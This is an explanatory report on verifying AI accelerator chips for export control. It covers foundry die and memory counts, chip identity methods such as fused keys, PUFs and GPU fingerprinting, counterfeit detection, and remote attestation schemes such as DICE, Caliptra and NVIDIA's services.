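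The Bureau of Industry and Security has amended the rule twice in 2026. In April, its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved a deadline from 13 April to 31 December. After that date, a designer can be authorised only if it has applied for approval, and that status lapses 180 days after it applies.

The second and much more significant amendment, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and removes some of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where AI chips need a licence. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and depends on where they or their ultimate parents are based.

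The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC could previously check the computing power and other technical features of certain Chinese designs and clear those that fell outside the controls. It can no longer do this for the affected customers, and it has ordered a halt to their work at 16 nm and below unless they obtain US licences. They can generally still order 28 nm and 40 nm chips, provided these don't use high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. One source said that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until the change.

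TSMC's new guidance also calls for closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, even when the order comes through a subsidiary in Europe or the United States. These checks seem better suited than chip measurements to a case like Sophgo's, but they depend on ownership records, which a determined buyer can make misleading.

### Counting the good dies

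The quarterly reports rely on the foundry's own figures. An outsider can test such figures with a materials balance, which compares what went into a factory with what came out. The first step is to work out how many dies fit on a wafer. For a wafer of diameter D and a die of area A, a common approximation is

n ≈ πD²/(4A) − πD/√(2A).

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and an 814 mm² die, the size of the H100's, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 candidate dies. The true number varies slightly with the die's shape and the spacing between dies.

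Ten thousand wafers would therefore carry about 630,000 candidate dies, some of them defective. If the yield (the share that works) is between 60% and 80%, the foundry ends up with between 378,000 and 504,000 good dies. An inspector who knows only the number of wafers can't narrow this range of 126,000 dies, each of which could become a powerful accelerator.

Yield is hard to guess from outside because large dies are so sensitive to small differences in the process. In the simplest model, defects land at random and a single one ruins a die, so that

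yield = e^(−A × defect density).

For an 814 mm² die, a yield of 80% corresponds to about 0.027 defects per square centimetre, and 60% to about 0.063. Epoch AI thinks the lower yield of larger dies is probably why Huawei's Ascend 950 has logic dies of only about 400 mm². Huawei now depends more on the Chinese foundry SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's.

To close the gap, an inspector would need the test result for every die. Each wafer map should contain 63 results, and the totals should satisfy

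candidates = good dies shipped + good dies in stock + failed dies + dies lost in broken wafers.

A foundry could still falsify the maps. If it achieved a yield of 80%, reported 60% and secretly sold the unreported good dies, it would claim 252,000 failed dies but have only 126,000, so counting the scrap would expose the fraud. If the unreported good dies were still in the scrap, half the scrap would work, and retesting ten dies chosen at random would find at least one good die 99.9% of the time. Both checks require the foundry to keep its scrap. If it crushes the failed dies, the inspector has only the maps to go on.

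Sorting dies into pass and fail is also too crude. NVIDIA sells the H100 with some of the die's processing blocks switched off, so a die with a defect in one block can still be sold. Another die might fail as an H100 but be good enough for a cheaper model. The records would have to give each die's grade, and an inspector would have to know which grades are worth diverting.

Wafers that the foundry never declared would not appear in the balance, and finding them might require foreign inspection of fabs. In the Sophgo case, nobody had to hide any wafers, because TSMC thought it was filling a legitimate order. The same formula gives about 80 candidate dies per wafer for a 665 mm² die, so 2 to 2.9 million good dies would have taken roughly 31,000 to 60,000 wafers at yields between 60% and 80%, which TSMC could hardly have overlooked.

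### Memory as a second count

High-bandwidth memory offers a partly independent check, because each model of accelerator needs a fixed number of stacks. The H100's package has room for six, but the standard 80 GB version uses five. If a foundry made 504,000 good dies and concealed 126,000 of them, it would need 2.52 million stacks to finish them all as H100s, which is 630,000 more than the 1.89 million needed for the 378,000 it declared. Only a few companies make these stacks. If they reported their deliveries, an inspector could divide the total by five to get an upper limit on the number of H100s, after allowing for stacks already in storage.

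Epoch AI uses a similar method to estimate Huawei's output in 2026. It adds up the chips that each source of memory could support:

| Ascend model | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, not stacked HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

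The total of 1.5 million matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the largest entry in the total comes from another press report about Huawei's plans.

A count of high-bandwidth memory stacks would miss half of the chips in the table, which use none. Most of the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled stacks, which the memory makers' current sales figures would omit or attribute to another buyer. Knowing the type of stack helps a little. Epoch AI assigns Huawei's stockpile to the 910C because most of it is an older type that doesn't fit the 950DT.

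Under a stronger check, each memory stack would have a serial number, and the packaging firm would record which stacks went into which package. A foundry could then hide accelerators only if the memory maker's records were wrong as well as its own. Memory makers can still be mistaken about their customers, as TSMC apparently was. A teardown of the 910C found memory from Samsung or SK Hynix beside the TSMC dies, although some of it may have been sold legally, since the United States didn't restrict exports of this kind of memory until December 2024.

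## How is a single chip given an identity that is hard to copy?

Counting accelerators and memory stacks by serial number works only if each number belongs to one chip. The table lists several ways a factory can give a chip an identity, roughly from weakest to strongest. They differ mainly in who can copy the identity.

| Identity | How it works | Who could copy it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Printed label | A sticker on the board or server shows a serial number | Anyone who handles the product after assembly |
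| Package mark | A laser or printer marks the outside of the chip's package | A dealer or recycler with grinding and printing equipment, after packaging |
| Electronic chip ID | A test machine writes a number permanently into the die | The foundry or test house, while writing the numbers; later, anyone who reads the number and builds a device that repeats it |
| Injected secret key | A machine at the factory makes a key and loads it into the chip | Whoever controls that machine, during loading; later, someone who extracts the key from the chip |
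| Key generated on the chip | The chip makes its own key and never outputs it | A foundry that weakened the chip's random number generator; later, someone who extracts the key |
| Physically unclonable function (PUF) | The chip derives its identity from random manufacturing differences | Someone who records the chip's responses during testing, or later learns to predict them |

### Marks and numbers

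Besides part numbers and lot codes, package marks can include the maker's name, the country of manufacture and certification marks, according to Ahmed and colleagues. None of this information is secret, and counterfeiters have good reason to change it because space-grade chips cost more than commercial ones. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* describes how some recyclers also replace the whole package, stripping the plastic or ceramic from a used die and encasing it again so that it looks new.

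An electronic chip ID survives repackaging because it is inside the die. Factories often store it in fuses, tiny elements that a test machine can blow but nobody can easily restore. If blowing a fuse changes a 0 to a 1, someone could turn the ID 0101 into 0111 but not into 0001. Rewritable memory doesn't have this protection. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (Talukder, Menon and colleagues, 2019) cites a demonstration that counterfeiters can alter the data stored on a memory module to make the module look like a better product.

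An electronic ID is a number that the chip outputs on request, so someone who reads it from a genuine H100 can program another device to output the same number. To prevent this, the checker has to ask a question whose answer a fraudster can't record in advance.

### Putting a secret key into the chip

A chip with a secret key can sign a fresh nonce each time someone checks it, so a fraudster cannot reuse an old reply. The strength of the identity depends on how the key got into the chip and who signed the key's certificate.

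Engineers call this stage key provisioning. It usually happens during testing, when a machine already has electrical contact with each chip. Caliptra, an open design for the root of trust in data-centre chips, has public documents that show the steps. (A root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds its secret key and starts before everything else.) AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA are among the companies behind the specification. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the work goes roughly as follows:

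1. The test machine unlocks a new chip and checks that it works.
2. It burns in the passwords that will control access to the chip's debugging functions.
3. It burns a seed, a 512-bit random number, into the chip's fuses.
4. The chip derives a key pair from the seed and outputs a request for a certificate, which contains the public key.
5. The test machine forwards the request to a hardware security module (HSM), a hardened device that holds the manufacturer's signing key. The HSM checks the request and signs the certificate.
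6. The test machine switches the chip permanently into its production state, which closes ordinary debugging access.

In the newer of Caliptra's two operating modes, either the chip's own random number generator or an outside machine can supply the seed, according to revision 2.0 of the main specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025). A dishonest operator of the outside machine could keep a copy of the seed or load it into two chips. Those two chips would then have the same private key, and nobody could tell them apart by their signatures. Making the seed on the chip removes this opportunity if the generator is really random. A foundry that had secretly limited the generator to a million possible seeds could try them all and find the key.

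The manufacturer also has to make sure that the HSM signs certificates only for real chips. The HSM receives a message from the factory's network and can't check the chip directly, so someone who controlled the test machine could send it a public key made on a laptop and might receive a genuine certificate for a chip that doesn't exist. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that an attacker could impersonate a chip this way with Caliptra's first version. In the second version, the chip adds a code to the request so that the HSM can detect a forgery. The code relies on a secret shared by the chip and the HSM, which the manufacturer also has to protect.

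OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, a specification from an open-source security-chip project, assumes that neither the foundry nor the outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) can be trusted to keep secrets. Only the chip under test and a dedicated machine with a hardware security module (HSM) hold secrets on the factory floor. The design also assumes that the foundry and the OSAT won't collude to defeat the step that recognises genuine chips. This seems reasonable for two independent companies, but less so if one company does both jobs or both answer to the same government.

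NVIDIA appears to follow the same general pattern. According to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page by the security software company Edgeless Systems, each H100 has a unique private key burned into its fuses during production, and NVIDIA's certificate authority certifies the matching public key. NVIDIA's documentation for a network switch tray describes a chain of certificates that runs from a root key, through an authority at headquarters, to a separate authority for each manufacturing facility. If a factory turned out to be dishonest, NVIDIA could revoke that factory's authority without affecting chips from the others, though this would also invalidate the certificates the factory had issued honestly.

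Buyers can reduce their dependence on the factory. A cloud company that commissions its own chips can sign their certificates itself when the chips arrive. Caliptra also lets a buyer burn extra random bits into a new chip, which then derives a second identity that nobody at the factory could have copied. This protects the buyer against a dishonest factory, but an export-control officer, who is worried about a dishonest buyer, would have to rely on the identity the chip received at the factory.

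Strict security on the test floor can be expensive. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that in 2020 Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon looked into doing final programming and testing in isolated secure rooms at a subcontractor. He estimated that this would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, because the rooms cost more to use and Infineon would have had to order a minimum quantity and guarantee full use of the capacity. Infineon chose instead to put a cryptographic key into each chip at its own factory. The buyer later gets a certificate online that lets it take control of the chip, and checks the chip's memory for anything that shouldn't be there.

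An extra $3 would hardly matter for an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The actual added cost could be higher, since a large accelerator takes longer to test, but cost seems a much weaker objection for AI chips than for microcontrollers.

### Using manufacturing differences as a fingerprint

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on random differences between chips, so the factory doesn't have to load an identity. A common type uses static random-access memory (SRAM), which most processors already contain. Each SRAM cell has two small circuits that drive each other to opposite values, and the cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The two circuits have the same design, but their transistors are never exactly alike, so most cells tend to settle at the value they took the last time the chip was switched on. The pattern across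 thousands of cells is the chip's fingerprint. Even the foundry can't deliberately make a second chip with the same pattern, because it doesn't control the differences.

The pattern varies slightly from one reading to the next. In *Silicon Dating*, Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020) switched on three models of microcontroller 51 times at 20 °C. In one model, 88% of the cells started with the same value every time, compared with about 78% in the other two. Ageing and changes in temperature or supply voltage can flip more bits, according to *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026).

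In the simplest method, the manufacturer enrols each chip before sale by sending it inputs, called challenges, and recording its responses. For an SRAM PUF, the challenge can be the set of memory addresses to read. A checker later sends one of these challenges and compares the new response with the recorded one, allowing for some noise.

Suppose that a response has 256 bits, and that the manufacturer takes several readings and stores the most common value of each bit. Each bit of a later reading differs from the stored value 5% of the time. Each bit of another chip's response differs 50% of the time. The checker accepts a chip if no more than 64 bits differ. If the bits are independent, the error rates are

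false rejection = Σ C(256, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁵⁶⁻ᵏ, for k from 65 to 256,

false match = Σ C(256, k) × 0.5²⁵⁶, for k from 0 to 64,

where C(256, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits differ.

| Chip being checked | Average number of differing bits | Standard deviation | Error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right chip | 12.8 | 3.5 | False rejection | 1 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| A different chip | 128 | 8 | False match | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

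Both errors are extremely unlikely. Ten million chips form about 50 trillion pairs, and the chance that at least one pair would match is about 1%.

Real chips can perform much worse. If heat or ageing raised the noise to 15%, the checker would reject the right chip about once in 100,000 attempts, which is still tolerable. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* warns of a more damaging problem, which is that certain memory positions may favour the same value on many chips. If 72% of chips favoured the same value at each position, two chips would differ in about 40% of their bits, and the false match rate would rise to one in 3 million. Among ten million chips, about 16 million pairs would then match falsely. A manufacturer can fix this with longer responses, but first it has to measure the bias on many chips.

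These rates also cover only accidental matches. A fraudster with a copy of the stored responses could simply send back the right answer.

### From a noisy response to a key

The chip can instead turn its PUF response into a secret key, so that nobody has to keep a list of responses. The chip must then recover exactly the same response every time, because a single flipped bit changes many bits of the key (*SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor*, 2025).

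*Serial Polar Automorphism Ensemble Decoders for Physical Unclonable Functions* (2025) describes a common way to correct the errors. The manufacturer takes a random codeword from an error-correcting code and combines it with the response using exclusive or (XOR), which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. The result is called helper data. For a five-bit piece of a response and a code whose only codewords are 00000 and 11111, the steps could be:

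- **Enrolment:** The response is 10110 and the random codeword is 11111. XOR gives the helper data 01001, which the manufacturer stores.
- **Later reading:** One bit has flipped, so the response is 10010. XOR with the helper data gives 11011.
- **Correction:** The nearest codeword to 11011 is 11111. XOR with the helper data gives 10110, the original response.

The chip repeats this for each piece of the response and hashes the result to get its key. The manufacturer can destroy the original reading after enrolment and keep the helper data in ordinary memory, as *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) explains.

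Error correction uses up much of the response. Someone who reads the helper data 01001 knows that the original response was either 10110 or 01001, so the five bits contain just one secret bit. A 256-bit key would therefore need 1,280 bits of response. The code can correct two errors in each group of five, but at 5% noise at least one of the 256 groups would still fail about a quarter of the time. Practical designs use stronger codes or choose more stable cells. The Hamming-code paper selects cells so stable that it needs to correct only one error.

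### Copying or predicting a PUF

PUFs differ greatly in how many challenges they accept. An SRAM PUF has few enough responses to fit in memory, so anyone who can read them all can copy them. A test house could do this during enrolment if the chip outputs raw responses. Hashing the responses helps, but *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* (2025) warns that an attacker who can choose the challenges may still be able to reconstruct the full SRAM response by comparing hashes, unless each hash also includes a nonce.

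Other PUFs accept so many challenges that nobody could record every answer. In an arbiter PUF, the challenge sets the routes of two electrical signals, and the output depends on which signal arrives first. A 64-bit challenge can take 2⁶⁴ values. But the arrival times in a simple arbiter PUF are sums of a small number of fixed delays. A machine-learning program can estimate those delays from a few thousand answers and then predict most of the others, so a fraudster could put the trained program in a fake chip. Simple arbiter PUFs therefore don't meet the usual assumption, set out in *A Security Framework for Chemical Functions* (2026), that nobody can calculate the answer to a random challenge without having the object.

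An attacker may even be able to make a physical copy of an SRAM PUF. A memory cell that holds a 1 for a long time becomes more likely to start at 0 when the chip powers on, and Williams and colleagues cite earlier work that used deliberate ageing to clone SRAM PUFs. For an accelerator, the safest choice is probably an SRAM PUF that produces a key and never outputs its responses, though a skilled attacker might still extract the key while the chip is using it.

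### Fingerprinting GPUs with software

Accelerators may also have usable fingerprints that nobody designed. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) looked for one in NVIDIA's H200, a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that most AI accelerators descend from. Their program makes the GPU's many processing units race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed, which varies between chips. A random number, or seed, sets some of the delays. A new seed produces a different fingerprint, so an owner can't simply replay an old answer.

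Tee and Happel ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on 24 rented H200s, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They used eight of every ten runs as registered fingerprints and the other two as tests, then averaged the results over the possible splits. The closest registered fingerprint came from the right chip in 98.8% of single tests (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they used the better match from two test runs, accuracy was 100% (interval 98.5% to 100%).

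This is a promising result for a method that needs no new hardware. But the program only had to pick out the right chip from 24, while a tracking system might cover millions. A server checking one particular chip would also need a threshold for rejecting impostors, and Tee and Happel don't report how often such a threshold would give the wrong answer. They note that they haven't established whether the fingerprints survive transport, power cycles, temperature changes or years of use.

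Security is also unproven. An adversary might learn to simulate the chip or run the program faster than expected. Speed matters because Tee and Happel want to estimate the chip's location from how long it takes to reply. Making a 2.9-second run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough time for a signal's round trip through optical fibre to a place about 2,900 kilometres further away.

The manufacturer would also need to register many seeds, because each one can be used safely only once. Checking a chip every week for five years would take 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed, registration would occupy each GPU for about 100 minutes before sale.

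### Adding a mark to an existing part

Many chips have neither a secret key nor a PUF, and redesigning them may be impractical. The US defence research agency DARPA (2014) launched a programme called SHIELD to address this, after more than a million suspect parts turned up in two years. Paper records alone seemed unlikely to solve the problem. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) gives the example of a fighter-jet component that changed hands 15 times before installation.

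SHIELD's solution was a "dielet", a chip 100 micrometres square that a manufacturer could place inside another chip's package. Defense One's *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program* (2015) reports contracts of $12.3 million for Northrop Grumman, $6.8 million for SRI International and $4.1 million for Draper Laboratory. For SRI's version, a machine programmed a 256-bit secret key into the dielet during wafer testing and enrolled the key with a server. A handheld reader powered the dielet by radio and passed messages between it and the server, and authentication took one or two seconds. Passive sensors could record signs that someone had heated or opened the package, and the dielet was fragile so that nobody could remove it intact.

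*Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, an article from the US military electronics association AFCEA, reports that the teams had demonstrated a proof of concept and that a dielet cost less than a cent, compared with 25 cents or more for existing security devices. DARPA was then looking for organisations to adopt the technology. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* now lists the programme as complete, but the dielet doesn't appear to have been widely adopted.

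A dielet would have several drawbacks for AI chips. The device that reads it has to be very close, but a heat sink normally covers an accelerator in a working server. SRI's server kept a copy of every dielet's key, so someone who stole the keys could imitate all the dielets. The dielet also identifies only the package it is in, so the manufacturer still has to make sure the right die is inside.

Other marks are applied to the surface of the part. The start-up DUST Identity coats parts with microscopic diamond particles, whose complex pattern a customer can scan and compare with a database, according to Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019). A manufacturer can also mix plant DNA into the ink on the package. These marks are harder to forge than print, but they identify only the surface, so if someone moved a coated lid to another package without damaging it,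 the mark would move too.

### Detecting used and relabelled chips

A secret key can show that a chip is genuine, but this does not rule out a recycled chip, which is also genuine. Williams and colleagues cite a figure that recycled parts make up 80% to 90% of counterfeits in circulation. To detect them, a buyer can look for signs of wear.

Williams and colleagues detect used chips through the same ageing effect that can disturb an SRAM PUF. Software tends to store more 0s than 1s, which gradually changes the values that memory cells take at start-up. The researchers aged microcontrollers artificially with high voltage and temperature, then measured how far their start-up patterns differed from those of new chips. The test correctly classified 84.1% of chips with the equivalent of five years' use and 72.9% of those with five months' use. If the tester knew something about the software, accuracy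 rose to 92.0% and 82.8%. The method doesn't require a record of the individual chip when new.

Ageing also changes a chip's electrical impedance, its resistance to alternating current. In *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis*, Safa, Mosavirik and Tajik (2023) detect this change without removing the chip, by sending signals into the board's power supply lines and measuring the reflections. They compared 22 genuine microcontrollers of two types with one artificially aged chip of each type, and both aged chips stood out clearly. Two aged chips are too few to estimate an error rate, and the method requires genuine samples for comparison.

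Electrical tests can also expose a false label. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* used the start-up patterns of 345 SRAM chips from five manufacturers to identify each chip's manufacturer and part number. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed detections, was 93% for the manufacturer but only 71% for the part number, so a cheap chip relabelled as a better one from the same manufacturer would be harder to catch. Talukder and colleagues identified memory modules from Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix by running them faster than specified and studying the errors. They tested ordinary modules, not high-bandwidth memory.

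None of these ageing and labelling tests used an AI accelerator. If a wear test proved reliable enough on accelerators, it might help an inspector check an owner's claim that a batch had stayed in storage.

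## How does a chip prove its identity and state to a distant checker?

Most tests for worn or relabelled chips need someone on site with equipment. Remote attestation lets a checker in another country verify a signed report from the chip over the internet. The report can support claims about the chip's identity and about the integrity of its firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip) and some of its settings, but not about the integrity of its circuits.

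### One exchange, step by step

Suppose an export officer wants to check a GPU in a data centre abroad. The owner's server carries the messages between them, and the owner may be dishonest. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. When the GPU starts, its root of trust hashes the firmware before running it and keeps the hash, which engineers call a measurement. Without this step, modified firmware could simply report the hash of the genuine version.
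2. The officer sends a nonce. This stops the owner from replaying a report that the GPU signed before the firmware changed.
3. The GPU signs the nonce and the measurements together. The owner's server can block the reply, but any alteration would make the signature invalid.
4. The officer follows the certificates from the GPU's public key up to the maker's root key. This stops the owner from signing a report with a key made on a laptop.
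5. The officer asks whether the maker has revoked any of the certificates. Otherwise a key that someone had stolen from one chip would remain useful forever.
6. The officer compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that the maker publishes for each firmware release. This exposes modified firmware, and also old releases with known flaws.

The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but a device may collect its measurements long before it signs them, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. If a GPU started three weeks ago and an attacker broke into its running firmware yesterday, today's report could still contain the good hash from start-up.

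### Measured boot and layered keys

Firmware loads in stages, and a compromised stage could misreport its own contents. In measured boot, each stage therefore hashes the next one before starting it. The first stage sits in read-only memory, so an attacker can't replace it with a software update. No earlier code can measure this first stage, so the checker has to trust the chip's maker. Measured boot only records the hashes, while a separate feature, secure boot, prevents the chip from running code that lacks a valid signature.

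The chip also needs somewhere safe to keep its signing key. If the running firmware could use the chip's main key, an attacker who took over the firmware could sign any measurement. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a design from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, solves this by giving each stage its own key. The chip starts with a unique secret S₀, and each stage computes the secret for the next one as

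Sₙ₊₁ = HMAC(Sₙ, H(code of the next stage)),

where HMAC is a hash function that also takes a secret as input. The stage derives a key pair from the new secret and signs a certificate that contains the new public key and the hash of the next stage's code. It then hands over the new secret and locks away its own.

If an attacker takes over version 7 of a chip's firmware while it is running, they can steal that version's key but can't work backwards to the earlier secret, so they can't obtain a certificate for a different hash. Once the maker releases version 8 with the flaw fixed, updated chips have new keys, and a checker can reject any report that relies on a version 7 certificate. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network processor uses DICE. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, one of its certificates contains a hash of the hardware configuration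 and the first changeable code, and another contains a hash of the main firmware.

### Who does what

Companies have built attestation systems that use different names for the same jobs, which makes it hard to see whom a checker is trusting. RFC 9334, written by Birkholz and colleagues and published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, provides a common vocabulary. Its official status is "informational", though people often call it an internet standard. It leaves the message formats to other specifications.

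| Role | Job | In a check of an NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | NVIDIA |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | NVIDIA |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | Usually NVIDIA's cloud service |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | A customer or, potentially, an export officer |

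NVIDIA can therefore fill three of the five roles.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for the verifier's result to reach the relying party. In the "passport model", the attester gets a signed result from the verifier and presents it as needed. In the "background-check model", the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. An officer who uses the passport model has to check that the signed result is recent. NVIDIA's signed results include the nonce, so an officer who chose the nonce can check this.

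### A shared protocol and an open root of trust

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry association DMTF, defines standard requests for certificates and signed measurements, so a server's management software can query parts from different makers in the same way. Version 1.4, published in May 2025, added signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, according to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025). In March 2026, DMTF (2026) announced that two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, had adopted and published the specifications.

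Products lag behind the latest version of the SPDM protocol. NVIDIA's GPU attestation report is an SPDM 1.1 message, and NVIDIA lists the same version for several network chips. The protocol did not support installing certificates from other parties until version 1.2.

SPDM standardises how a checker queries a chip but doesn't show outsiders how the chip protects its key. Many makers use proprietary roots of trust that outsiders can't inspect. They can inspect Caliptra, the open design whose factory steps appear in the previous section, because its hardware and firmware code is public. Its developers want makers to use that code without modification. Caliptra combines measured boot with DICE, and its certificates show whether someone has unlocked the chip's debugging functions. Before its main firmware starts, it can store at most eight measurements from the rest of the chip. If the chip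 sends more, attestation must stay off until a full restart, since otherwise some code could run unrecorded.

Caliptra still depends partly on the chip around it. In Caliptra's older operating mode, the surrounding chip measures its own firmware and sends Caliptra the results. The threat table in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* lists false measurements from that chip as a possible attack but gives no mitigation. In the newer mode, Caliptra itself authenticates more of the firmware.

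CHIPS Alliance (2025) released the hardware code for Caliptra 2.1 in October 2025, and engineers were working on version 2.2 in August 2026. Microsoft, one of the project's founders, reports "broad adoption". CHIPS Alliance says Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. These commitments are better evidence that the companies plan to use Caliptra than that they have shipped chips containing it.

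### How NVIDIA checks its GPUs

An NVIDIA GPU that supports attestation uses its factory-installed key to sign measurements of its start-up firmware, its fuse settings and other firmware that the driver loads onto it, according to an answer in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. Despite the name "driver measurements", the check doesn't cover the driver itself, which runs on the server's main processor (CPU). The user who started the thread had loaded a modified driver, and the GPU still passed.

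The GPU's report normally goes to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which checks it and returns a signed token. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 items that the current version of the token can contain for each GPU. They include whether the nonce matches, whether the certificates are valid, whether the measurements match, whether debugging is enabled, and the GPU's model and unique ID. None of them identifies the GPU's owner or location.

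Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service from NVIDIA, became generally available in May 2026, as Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports. It can run integrity checks daily or on demand. The owner has to install the software, so the service suits an honest owner looking for faults much better than an export officer who suspects the owner. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only for NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The older H100 and H200 can produce attestation reports by other means, but they don't get these routine checks.

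An outside checker can do part of the work without NVIDIA's servers:

| Check | What the checker needs | Contact with NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce and signature | The GPU's report and certificate | None |
| Certificate chain | NVIDIA's root certificate | One download |
| Measurements | A signed file of reference values | A download for each new firmware version |
| Revocation | The current status of each certificate | A fresh answer for each check |
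| Safety of the firmware | The source code or an independent audit | NVIDIA's cooperation |

Anyone can list and download the reference files from an NVIDIA service, according to IETF documentation. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the local tool still uses the company's reference and revocation services, although NVIDIA's *Integration Options* advertises local checking with "zero network dependencies after initial setup". A checker who stayed offline would have to save the reference files and do without fresh revocation data. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes another option, Trust Outpost, which stores reference and revocation data at the customer's site, but access requires an agreement with the company. The stored revocation data would be only as recent as the last update.

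A verifier run by another company may not check a chip independently of its maker. When a customer asks Intel to check a CPU and an NVIDIA GPU together, Intel verifies the CPU's evidence but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA.

### What a valid report leaves open

A smuggled GPU with genuine firmware can pass all these checks, because the maker's certificate doesn't show who owns the chip. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about laptops. A company that wants to let only its own laptops onto its network, rather than every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer, needs separate information about each device.

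Caliptra goes slightly further by requiring firmware to carry the owner's signature as well as the maker's, and the chip reports a hash of the owner's public key. This could help a cloud company recognise its own machines, but it would be much less useful to an export officer, because a front company can hold a key, and the key can be passed to someone else without changing the report.

The report also does not show where the chip is. A server at the declared site could forward the officer's nonce to a GPU in another country and return a valid answer. NVIDIA collects the IP addresses of users of its attestation service, but an owner can route traffic through another country. Timing the reply may reveal more about the chip's location, as a later section explains.

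Attestation can't show that an operator has no chips beyond the ones that report. If an operator has a licence for 1,000 GPUs and the officer receives 1,000 valid reports with different IDs, at least 1,000 GPUs are working somewhere. Another 200 could be in the same building, switched off or disconnected from the network. To find them, the officer would need sales records or an inspection.

A checker can learn about chips more easily when they are working together. NVIDIA's attestation claims can include identifiers for the links between GPUs and the switches that join them. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest encrypting the connections between accelerators, which could help a checker verify which ones belong to a cluster. Neither method would reveal a spare GPU in storage.

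A matching measurement shows that the GPU loaded a firmware release that NVIDIA approved, but that release could contain a flaw or a deliberate backdoor. The measurements also don't identify what the GPU is doing, because a GPU with the same approved firmware can run a weather forecast or train an AI model.

### From one chip to a whole server

An AI server typically contains several GPUs, plus CPUs, network cards and switches. Birkholz and colleagues call this a composite device. One part, the lead attester, collects signed evidence from the others and adds its own evidence about how they fit together. In a server, the management controller could do this job. The checker can then tell which parts supplied evidence, but not whether they are the parts the factory installed.

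A platform certificate can fill this gap. The manufacturer signs a list of the server's components, with their serial numbers and, where possible, references to their own certificates, and ties the list to a key in the server. The Trusted Computing Group has defined a standard format for these certificates. NVIDIA is building something related for its newest racks. Its *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* includes platform-identity certificates for the switch trays of Vera Rubin systems.

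Suppose a certificate lists GPUs A to H, and a later check produces valid reports from A to G and from another GPU, X. X is genuine but isn't on the list, so someone has replaced H. H may have broken down, or the owner may have sold it to a prohibited buyer. To tell which, the checker needs a signed amendment from the repairer, recording that X replaced H, and evidence of where H went. The Trusted Computing Group's format allows for such amendments, called delta certificates, but an owner and a repairer could collude to sign a false one.

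The checker would miss some replacements. A part without a secret key can be identified only by its serial number, which a substitute can copy. Even a part with a key could be removed unnoticed if the server forwarded the checker's questions to the part's new location. Checking that H responds over the server's internal connections makes this harder, but the checker must then trust the component that reports on those connections.

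### Depending on the maker's key

All of these GPU checks depend on NVIDIA's root key. Whoever controlled it could certify keys for chips that don't exist, and whoever controlled the keys for the reference files could approve malicious firmware. Either way, the reports would look valid. NVIDIA could also make genuine chips fail the checks by revoking their certificates. A US official may be comfortable with this arrangement, but a rival government would have good reason to worry that Washington could pressure the company.

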